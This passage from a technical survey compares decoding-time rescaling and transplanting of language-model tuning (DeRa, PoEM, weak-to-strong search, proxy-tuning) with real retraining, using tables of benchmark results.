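Hamidieh and colleagues measured this error in real models in an appendix to their study of combining models tuned for different rewards. They tested three combinations, of two, four and eight rewards, each at two decoding strengths. At each setting they sampled 64 responses to each of 16 prompts from the per-token decoder. They weighted each response by the product of its local normalizers so that the weighted samples approximate the exact distribution.

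They had also trained a model by reinforcement learning on each combined reward, so they could check which distribution was closer to the trained model's. The last two columns of the table show the KL divergence from the trained model to each distribution, as a fraction of its divergence to the reference model. A value of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Rewards combined | Scaling factor | KL between decoder and exact distribution | Effective share of samples | Distance to trained model, decoder | Distance to trained model, exact |
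|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The exact distribution and its per-token approximation differ noticeably, and the difference grows with more rewards or greater strength. The exact distribution is further from the trained model than the approximation in all six settings, and this result is statistically significant in five. The choice between them barely affects the reward, which reweighting changed by at most 0.03 standardized units. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that per-token normalization is not what limits their method on these models.

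The estimates in the bottom rows are less certain. An effective share of 0.11 means that 64 weighted responses carry about as much information as seven unweighted ones. Reweighting also can't include a response that the decoder never produced, so the true gap between the two distributions may be larger than the estimate in the third column.

### Why exact normalization could do worse

The exact distribution matches ideal training, which real runs don't reach. In the A/B example, reinforcement learning starts from the reference model, where A leads to a lower average reward than B, so the first updates would make A less likely. Training would start to favor A only after it had made the good ending common. A run with $\beta = 0.5$ that stopped early could easily finish closer to the decoder's 0.5 than to the exact 0.735. The models in the test also came from GRPO, which doesn't lead to the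 exponential solution in the proofs.

Errors in the log-ratio may matter too. Suppose the tuned model gives a token far too high a probability at one point in a response. The decoder will choose that token too often, but only when it reaches that point. Under exact normalization, the large local normalizer also raises the probability of every earlier token that leads there. Because the exact distribution weights each token by everything that can follow it, it is more exposed to errors at later tokens.

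Many samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one, for example by keeping only the $k$ most likely. The remaining probabilities must then be renormalized, either at each token (local normalization) or once over whole texts (global normalization). *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Local normalization gave text closer to human writing in most configurations. For the largest model with $k = 100$, it scored 0.38 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of that similarity, while global normalization scored 0.06.

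Gareev and colleagues suggest three reasons. Global normalization produced shorter texts, it favored high-probability texts that are often dull or incoherent, and it did nothing to discourage repetitive loops. The first reason may not apply to rescaling. When a sampler discards tokens, each local normalizer is the share of probability the sampler keeps, which is at most 1, so every additional token counts against a text under global normalization. In rescaling with $\lambda$ above 1, the local normalizers are at least 1, so exact normalization would tend to favor longer responses.

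Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They prompted GPT-2 with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find physicists who are also authors. Multiplying token by token favored openings such as "a", which are likely after either prompt, and led to completions like "a great guy". Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked for a favorite physicist and author. These scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-completion product and 0.090 with the per-token product.

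The two prompts call for very different completions, and which one will follow is hard to predict from the first token. Hamidieh and colleagues combined models that had all moved a modest distance from the same starting point, so exact normalization had less to correct. They judged products by closeness to a trained model, whereas Chan and colleagues judged them by how well they captured the intended meaning. Chan and colleagues also combined larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as writing database queries and solving arithmetic problems. Accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation of the whole-response product was closer. Exact normalization may therefore be worth pursuing for users who want the best answer, even if it predicts the results of retraining less well.

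### Longer responses

Hamidieh and colleagues tested a very small model with responses of at most 96 tokens, while models that reason before answering often write thousands. The rewards mostly measured style, such as vocabulary diversity and readability. Many tokens contribute a little to such a reward, and few early choices decide the outcome. In a long mathematical solution, the choice of method near the start can determine whether the answer is right, so it is much more like the choice between A and B.

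Gareev and colleagues proved that, for some language models, the KL divergence between local and global normalization grows at least in proportion to the maximum length $T$ when the sampler discards tokens. It never exceeds $T\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability that the sampler keeps at any step. If the sampler always keeps at least 90%, the limit for 512 tokens is 54.

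The theorem doesn't cover rescaling, but the A/B example shows that the divergence can grow linearly with response length there too. At $\lambda = 2$, the KL divergence from the decoder to the exact distribution is 0.125. If a response consisted of 100 independent choices of this kind, with their rewards added together, the divergence would be 12.5. Whether it grows this way in real models depends on how often early tokens affect the value of later ones, which the short-response test can't measure.

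Exact sampling also becomes harder as the gap grows. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed for reweighting rises exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the largest gap in the table grew in proportion to length, it would be about 28 for a 1,000-token response, and reweighting would need on the order of a trillion samples.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Chan and colleagues used, reduces the computation needed by correcting responses while they are still incomplete. It grows several responses in parallel and weights each by its local normalizers so far. When the weights become too uneven, it drops some of the low-weight responses and continues with copies of the high-weight ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the same idea to power sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes an earlier approach that repeatedly proposes changes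 to a sequence and accepts or rejects them according to their likelihood. But according to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), samplers for the power distribution still fail to reproduce it accurately with realistic amounts of computation. For long responses, the per-token decoder may be the only practical choice despite its error.

### Scoring chunks instead of tokens

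In 2024, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, proposed a way to use a source pair's log-ratio without changing the target model's next-token probabilities. The large target model writes several candidate passages, and the small source pair chooses among them. The search starts with $W$ copies of the prompt and repeats these steps:

1. For each unfinished response, the large model samples $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens.
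2. The small pair computes the log-ratio of each extended response, from its first token to its latest.
3. The search keeps the $W$ responses with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.

When all the remaining responses are complete, the search returns the one with the highest log-ratio. If $L$ is long enough to cover a whole response and $W$ is 1, this is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ full responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score.

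The theory of soft values explains why unfinished responses can be judged by their log-ratios. Adding up the token log-ratios cancels the intermediate values and leaves the difference between the value of the response so far and the value of the prompt, divided by $\beta$. All candidates share the same prompt, so ranking them by log-ratio ranks them by value. These values belong to the small model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the large model may not achieve them. Because the small pair scores text that has already been generated, the large model can have a different vocabulary or be available only through an interface that returns text.

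In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write positive movie reviews and to summarize Reddit posts. They used the tuned model to guide two larger GPT-2 models, as well as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and $L = 5$. On summarization, the search clearly beat both best-of-16 sampling and the per-token decoder, and came close to tuning the large models directly. On movie reviews, the per-token decoder did better with its best scaling factor, 4, on models that shared the small model's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing the sentiment of a review mostly means replacing single words, while a good summary depends on longer passages. This fits their finding that short chunks worked best for reviews and chunks of intermediate length for summaries. The comparison with the decoder also reflects a difference in computation,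 because the search chose among 16 candidates at each stage and the decoder wrote one response.

The search has no scaling factor, so it has no particular retrained model to match. Its strength depends on the number of candidates and the length of the chunks, and a more thorough search can over-optimize the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues saw signs of this in a related experiment, where they searched for the summaries to which a DPO-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters assigned the highest probability. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

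Zhou and colleagues also tried the search on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's responses. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and its version before preference tuning, to guide models that had already been preference-tuned. The win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models' win rates were only about 10%, so a weak pair's log-ratio could improve much stronger models of that generation. Zhou and colleagues did not tune the large models directly, because they considered it nearly impossible to reproduce the small models' training. These results therefore don't show how much of the benefit of real tuning the search obtained.

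## Rescaling compared with real retraining

The most direct test of rescaling is to train a second model at the strength that rescaling is meant to imitate, then compare it with the rescaled model. This requires the repeated training that rescaling is meant to avoid, and most models tested this way are small.

### Summaries at six regularization strengths

Liu and colleagues proposed rescaling in 2024 and called their per-token decoder DeRa, short for decoding-time realignment. They first tested it with a simple reward, which was 0 for summaries with a length between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. They fine-tuned Google's T5-small model to summarize news articles, then trained it further on this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, at $\beta = 0.1$. Rescaled and retrained models obtained similar rewards across the range of $\lambda$,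 and their summaries had similar distributions of length.

The second test was more realistic. Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons, again at $\beta = 0.1$. They rescaled this model with $\lambda$ set to 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained separate models at the matching values of $\beta$, from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 then compared pairs of the models' summaries for 1,000 posts.

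Liu and colleagues plotted the win rates but did not tabulate them. They report that rescaled and retrained models generally agreed well, even with $\lambda$ above 1. In both kinds of model, some values of $\beta$ below 0.1 gave summaries that beat those of the original tuned model, so the original $\beta$ of 0.1 was too high. When they repeated the experiment with DPO, also at $\beta = 0.1$, the rescaled models suggested that the penalty was too weak and $\beta$ should be larger. A good $\beta$ for one training method may therefore not suit another.

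Rescaling matched retraining less closely on a second measure, the share of cases in which a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. Rescaled and retrained models scored about the same when $\lambda$ was small, but the gap widened as $\lambda$ grew. Two models can therefore win about equally often while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text.

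Liu and colleagues also used rescaling to choose a single value of $\beta$ for retraining. They varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model whose developers had used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and measured the results on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The score was close to its peak at $\lambda = 1$ and only slightly lower at 0.5, so they retrained the model at $\beta = 0.2$. The retrained model scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it solved 30.0%, against 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the reference model. The researchers had correctly predicted from the rescaled results that MT-Bench would barely change. They guessed that math would improve because preference tuning generally weakens it, and did not first measure the gain on the rescaled model.

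### The same test with image models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh et al., 2026) applies rescaling to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the reference and tuned models both predict a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner image. A geometric mixture of two Gaussians with the same variance is a Gaussian with that variance and mean $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\mu_{\mathrm{tuned}}$. Mixing step by step is an approximation, as is mixing token by token in a language model.

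They trained the image generator SDXL at six values of $\beta$ from 500 to 10,000 (the scale differs from that of language models) and used each version to imitate the others. PickScore, a reward model that predicts which of two images people will prefer, scored the results for 500 prompts. In the 15 pairs with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the average difference between the rescaled and retrained models' scores was 0.00036. This is small partly because PickScore varies little. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.0014, so the average difference was about a quarter of it, and the largest difference, 0.0011, was about three-quarters.

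With $\lambda$ above 1, the images became worse and showed artifacts like those of over-optimization. Manujith and colleagues warn that the mixture's variance may become invalid in this range. This can't happen when the two variances are equal, as in their main theorem, so the artifacts probably have another cause.

### Putting the adjustment into one model

Rescaling requires running two models, which doubles the computation. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues suggest using rescaling to find a good strength and then retraining at that strength, as they did with Zephyr. Averaging the two models' weights also avoids the extra computation, but they found it performed worse than combining their logits.

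Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, offer two other solutions. The first is to train the reference model to reproduce the rescaled next-token probabilities for a chosen $\lambda$. They tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, as the reference and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview as the tuned model. Other developers had made the tuned model from the reference with 3,800 GPU-hours of training on math problems. Each new model took only 200 training steps of 16 examples each. The table shows accuracy on two years of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and on the MATH-500 problem set.

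| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Original tuned model | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% | 42% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 31.3% | 27.5% | 84.0% | 48% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |

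A moderate increase in $\lambda$ shortened the reasoning further with little or no loss of accuracy. The apparent gain at $\lambda = 1.5$, from 37.5% to 41.3%, is small: nine more correct answers out of 240, with eight attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems.

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the procedure, treating the model from $\lambda = 2$ as the new tuned model and doubling again. If the arithmetic were exact, this would be the same as $\lambda = 4$ and would reduce tokens by between 42% and 48%. It actually reduced them by 55%, more than at $\lambda = 10$. A third doubling should have matched $\lambda = 8$, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 14.6%. Each round of training evidently adds its own changes, perhaps because the training examples were solutions of limited length.

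The second solution keeps $\lambda$ adjustable after training. Zhu, Zhang and Wang introduced it a few months earlier in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025). They copy the model's first layer, set the copy so that it initially passes its input through unchanged, and insert it before the original layers. Preference tuning changes only this added layer. During generation, the model processes the text twice, with and without the added layer, and combines the two sets of logits. This method needs only one copy of the other layers' weights, but it stores twice as many intermediate results and generates text more slowly than an ordinary model.

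For Qwen2.5-7B, training the added layer took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model. At $\lambda = 1$, the model with the added layer won 25.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for response length, about the same as full DPO's 25.2%.

Zhu and colleagues trained another added layer to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer briefly. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the average response on AIME 2024 shrank from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 43% to 11%. So a small change in $\lambda$ can switch a model from one way of answering to another. A negative $\lambda$ pushed the model away from brief answers, and at −0.25 its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 52% to 55%.

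### When retraining changes less than rescaling

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at two values of $\beta$ while choosing their settings. These runs can serve as a test of rescaling against retraining, though they were not intended as one. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged both.

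| Layers trained | Change in $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Original tuned model | Rescaled | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 to 0.005 | 2 | 25.2 / 45.5 | 36.5 / 58.0 | 26.9 / 46.7 |
| Added layer only | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.5 | 25.7 / 45.1 | 14.2 / 30.5 | 17.5 / 33.2 |

Halving the log-ratio gave scores within about three points of those from retraining with twice the $\beta$. Doubling it was a much worse match for retraining with half the $\beta$, because it raised the fully tuned model's scores by 11 to 13 points, while retraining raised them by only one or two.

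One possible reason is that full DPO made a single pass over the data and stopped before the penalty had much effect. Halving a penalty that wasn't limiting the model would change little, but doubling the log-ratio doubles the distance from the reference regardless of what limited it. This doesn't explain why $\beta$ made such a difference to the added layer. The result of retraining also depends on other settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, halving $\beta$ lowered the fully tuned model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 31.0% to 9.7%. These are single training runs, so some of the differences may be chance. Still, they show that "the model that half the $\beta$ would have produced" isn't always a well-defined target.

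If training stops early, a larger $\lambda$ may be closer to longer training than to a weaker penalty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer. They measured the probability that successive checkpoints gave to each token in a fixed set of reasoning texts written by the base model. For most tokens, the log-probability changed almost linearly with training time, which explained more than 70% of its variation. This held in 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several training algorithms.

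If training followed an exactly straight line, doubling the log-ratio at step 500 would predict the model at step 1,000, whatever the value of $\beta$. Wang and colleagues extrapolated models' outputs in this way and compared the results with continued training. The extrapolated models scored 4.2% better on average on math and coding tests, and kept improving past the point where real training collapsed. Extrapolation was therefore useful, but it failed to predict what late training would do.

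### Over-optimization as lambda grows

If rescaling accurately imitates weak regularization, it should reproduce its flaws too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. The experiment used a length reward, which a model can earn by copying the article and stopping at the right length. As this reward rose, PaLM 2 judged the summaries of both the rescaled and the retrained models to be worse, so rescaling correctly predicted that retraining would produce a bad model.

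Other failures may come from the arithmetic itself. Liu and colleagues tuned a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as natural prose without adding new claims. Near $\lambda = 0$ it invented content, and at $\lambda = 2$ it invented less. At $\lambda = 5$ it copied the list almost word for word and inserted stray characters. Copying is a plausible way to over-optimize this reward, because copied text adds no new claims. The stray characters are harder to attribute, because the researchers did not train a model at $\beta = 0.02$ for this task to show whether real training would have produced them.

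A large $\lambda$ can produce such errors. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a million, and the tuned model happens to give it one in ten thousand, a ratio of 100. At $\lambda = 2$, the token's weight before normalization is $10^{-6} \times 100^2$, or 0.01. At $\lambda = 5$ it is $10^{-6} \times 100^5$, or 10,000, while all the tokens that tuning left unchanged have a combined weight of at most 1. Sampling would produce the nonsense token almost every time.

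Problems can appear at much smaller values. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B with the added layer.

| $\lambda$ | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5% |

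The model got better at answering a first question but worse at follow-up questions and arithmetic. Its preference data contained only single-turn conversations, and Zhu and colleagues interpret the decline on second turns as overfitting to the reward. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by Arena-Hard alone would miss this decline. Because $\lambda$ can be changed during a conversation, Zhu and colleagues also tried lower values, between 0 and 0.7, for the second answer. Second-turn scores stayed between 7.2 and 7.7, even when the first answer used $\lambda = 2$. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens all the effects of the tuning, including those of safety tuning.

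Some models can be extrapolated further than others before their performance drops. In the same study, two-model rescaling with $\lambda = 2$ raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.2% to 28.6%, but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 11.4% to 4.5% and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 8.4% to 4.5%. The published AlpacaEval scores for the two smaller rescaled models are identical to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.2 3B improved and Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse.

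### Predicting the result of training on a new reward

Changing $\lambda$ adjusts the strength of a reward that a model has already learned from. Hamidieh and colleagues attempted something harder with PoEM, which combines models tuned for other rewards to predict the result of training on a new one. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-0.6B. They tuned copies of it, which they call experts, on 20 simple text statistics, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, once with GRPO and once with DPO. They trained other sets of experts with PPO on published reward models. For every new reward, they also trained a model directly so that they could compare the prediction with a real result.

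PoEM finds the weights of the combination by regression:

1. Collect several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and score them with the new reward.
2. Compute every expert's log-ratio for the same responses.
3. For each prompt, subtract the average from the scores and from the log-ratios. This removes the unknown constant in the reward, which depends only on the prompt.
4. Find the weights $\alpha_k$ for which $\beta\sum_k \alpha_k \times$ (log-ratio of expert $k$) best matches the scores.

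With four responses per prompt, about 100 prompts gave nearly the same weights as 323 prompts did, but 25 were too few. The per-token decoder then adds the weighted log-ratios to the reference model's log-probabilities.

The weights determine the direction of the change but not always its size, because GRPO and DPO discard the reward's scale. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, and GRPO divides by that number, so it effectively trains on 1.41 times the average. The average of the two experts' log-ratios isn't rescaled this way, so it needs $\lambda = 1.41$ to match a run with $\beta$ unchanged, and $\lambda$ alone no longer determines the equivalent $\beta$. With four uncorrelated rewards and equal weights, the factor would be 2.

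Hamidieh and colleagues estimate this factor from the sizes of the log-ratios, without further training. The PPO runs needed no correction.

### How close the predictions came

Two training runs with the same reward don't give exactly the same model. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore repeated some of the direct training runs with a different random seed or prompt order. If a prediction is as close to the first run as the second run is, it is as good as anyone could expect.

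The table covers new rewards formed as weighted sums of the experts' rewards. A reward error of 0 means the prediction gained as much reward as the directly trained model, and 1 means it was as far off as the reference model. The distance is again the KL divergence from the directly trained model, as a fraction of the reference model's. All errors and distances are medians.

| Experts | New rewards | Error, fitted weights | Error, known weights | Error, second run | Distance, known weights |
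|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text statistics, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Text statistics, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Four reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | – | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | – | 0.58 |

The predictions were often nearly as good as a second run. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the GRPO training for nine of the rewards. On those nine, the prediction and the second run had the same median error, though the second run had a smaller error on six.

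With DPO, by contrast, the predictions gained about the right amount of reward, but on 19 of 32 rewards they were further from the trained model than the reference model was. They raised the reward by changing the text in different ways than training did. They would have passed a test that measured only reward.

For the GRPO experts, using the single expert with the largest weight worked about as well as combining them. Combining helped more when rewards conflicted. In one experiment, the researchers tuned one expert for correct mathematical answers and another for short ones, then predicted the results of training on three mixtures of the two goals. PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a model actually trained on each mixture, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

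### Rewards outside the combination

Few new rewards are exact sums of old ones. For those that are not, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a coverage score, the share of the new reward's variation that the regression explains on prompts left out of the fit. They test the score by removing each expert in turn and predicting that expert from the rest.

Predictions with high coverage recovered a median of 55% of the reward gain for the GRPO experts and 69% for the DPO experts, compared with 22% and 29% for predictions with low coverage. Across these and a set of ten experts trained on varied reward models, only 3 of the 23 high-coverage predictions neither recovered half of the gain nor ended up closer to the trained model than the reference was, compared with 15 of the 27 low-coverage predictions. Increasing $\lambda$ did not make up for low coverage. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 increased the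 median recovery for GRPO rewards with high coverage from 18% to 64%, while those with low coverage reached only 26%.

The score is less reliable for comparing different sets of experts. The four experts trained on well-regarded reward models had coverage below 0.12, but the others recovered 56% to 83% of each one's gain because those reward models largely agree.

The best result came from predicting the effect of training on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Combining five experts trained on smaller reward models from the same family recovered all of the reward gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the directly trained model than a second training run was. This was a favorable case, because the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one. Combining nine experts trained on reward models from other developers recovered only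 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from generating 16 responses and keeping the one that the large reward model scored highest.

These predictions work because different rewards change the model in similar ways. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the effective number of independent directions among the 20 GRPO experts. The experts' weight changes were almost completely independent of one another, but their log-ratios had only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. For the ten experts trained on varied reward models, nine of the log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth, compared with only 50% for the rewards.

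Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have only a few behaviors that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards may favor some of the same behaviors. The finding depends partly on which model wrote the responses being measured. For the ten varied experts, the gap narrowed to 6.1 directions against 8.0 when the responses came from the experts instead of the reference model. For the four well-regarded reward models, the gap appeared only on the reference model's responses.

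PoEM runs every expert in the combination at each token, so it is more practical for previewing the effects of training on a reward than for serving users. A preview would be most valuable if it revealed side effects that the reward doesn't measure, but Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether PoEM predicts them.

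## Benchmark tests of transplanting a small model's tuning into a larger one

Comparing a rescaled model with a retrained one usually takes extra training runs, but developers have often already trained the models needed to test a transplant. For example, Meta released Llama 2 in several sizes, each with a base version and a chat version. Researchers can add the log-ratio between the small chat and base models to a large base model, then compare the result with Meta's large chat model. Most tests of transplanting work this way. They compare benchmark scores, which is a rough test because two models can earn the same score with very different responses.

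### One formula with two purposes

Mitchell and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning in October 2023, and Liu and colleagues introduced proxy-tuning in January 2024. Both methods use the per-token decoder for transplanting. Rearranging its sum of logits gives a second way to read it:

$$h_{\mathrm{target}} + (h_{\mathrm{tuned}} - h_{\mathrm{ref}}) = h_{\mathrm{tuned}} + (h_{\mathrm{target}} - h_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

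A transplant can be seen as giving a small model's tuning to a large base model, or as giving a small tuned model the benefit of larger-scale pretraining. A useful transplant should therefore perform better than both the large base model and the small tuned model. If the small tuned model did equally well alone, there would be no reason to run three models.

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula mainly to find out which abilities improve with larger-scale pretraining alone and which improve with larger-scale tuning alone. Liu and colleagues used standard benchmarks to measure how much of the benefit of direct tuning the formula provided.

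### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and of Falcon with 7 and 180 billion. For the original Llama, they used base models with 7 and 65 billion parameters and Vicuna chat models with 7 and 33 billion. There was no larger Vicuna, so the 65-billion-parameter target had no directly tuned version.

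The tests compared four models in each family: the small tuned model, the large tuned model, and two combinations. "Up-scaling" added the small pair's log-ratio to the large base model, which is the usual transplant. "Down-scaling" added the large pair's log-ratio to the small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who can run it already has the large tuned model, but it isolates the effect of tuning at a larger scale.

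Each model answered 256 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues, which are mostly everyday requests, and 256 from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model was at 0 and the large tuned model was at 1.

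Up-scaling obtained nearly 70% of the gain in factuality, averaged over the three families and two datasets. It also made responses somewhat more helpful, but down-scaling improved helpfulness more and factuality less. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mainly makes responses more helpful. If so, a transplant can't fully match tuning the large model directly, because a large model learns something from tuning that the small model's log-ratio doesn't contain.

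The factuality result depends on how reliably GPT-4 checks facts. Mitchell and colleagues had people check 100 responses from a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model for factual errors. Their judgments of whether a response contained any error matched GPT-4's only 61% of the time. GPT-4 had found errors in about half of this model's responses, so random answers would have matched about 50% of the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If that rate held for all the disagreements, GPT-4 was wrong on about 9% of the responses, plus any on which the human raters made the same mistake. GPT-4 may well have been the better judge, but the evidence for this is the researchers' own reading of 30 cases.

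They also checked whether extreme ratios for unlikely tokens cause trouble, by ignoring the ratio between the large and small base models' probabilities for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely choices. Without this filter, the up-scaled Llama 2 model made 0.300 factual errors per response. Keeping the ratio only for the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability lowered this to 0.289, while stricter filters raised it to about 0.35. Helpfulness hardly changed. Extreme ratios were therefore not a serious problem at $\lambda = 1$ for these models and prompts.

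In a separate experiment, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to tune one copy of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Changing the proportions in which they mixed the two log-ratios shifted the model smoothly from more helpful to less harmful. Adding the same mixtures to the 70-billion-parameter base model produced more helpful responses than the 7B models gave at the same rate of harmful responses. Users can therefore adjust the balance without retraining. The researchers did not train a model on each mixture, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would have given the same trade-off.

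### Proxy-tuning Llama 2

Liu and colleagues added the log-ratio between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat and base models to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. Their tests included AlpacaFarm, GSM8K, ToxiGen and TruthfulQA. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with another one. TruthfulQA consists of misleading questions and has a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version, which counts answers that are both true and informative.

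Their main measure was the gap closed, which is the transplant's gain over the large base model divided by the directly tuned model's gain. They reported that the transplant closed 91% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model and 88% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The table gives the larger model's scores in percent. The last two columns give the gap closed on each benchmark, first by the transplant and then by the small chat model alone.

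| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B chat | Transplant | 70B chat | Gap closed, transplant | Gap closed, 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm wins | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |

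The five values for the transplant average about 87%, slightly below the published 88%, and those for the small chat model average about 76%. A user could therefore get most of the 88% by running the small chat model alone, without transplanting. For the 13-billion-parameter target the difference is smaller, with 91% for the transplant and about 87% for the small chat model.

The small chat model scores well on this measure because the base model performs so badly. Liu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and without them a base model often fails to address the question at all. Much of the gap therefore comes from whether a model answers the question, and even a weak chat model can close that part. Mitchell and colleagues' scale avoids this problem because it starts from the small tuned model's score. On that scale, the transplant would score 70% for AlpacaFarm, 31% for GSM8K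 and 27% for multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The score is not meaningful for the other two tests, because the large chat model did no better on them than the small one.

A surplus on one test also offsets a shortfall on another in the average. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the transplant gave true answers 92.3% of the time and the large chat model 85.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage knowledge that a transplant leaves intact. This could be a practical advantage, but if the goal is to imitate direct tuning, it is an error of 5.5 points on the combined score. Counting TruthfulQA as 100% instead of 121% would lower the average to 83%.

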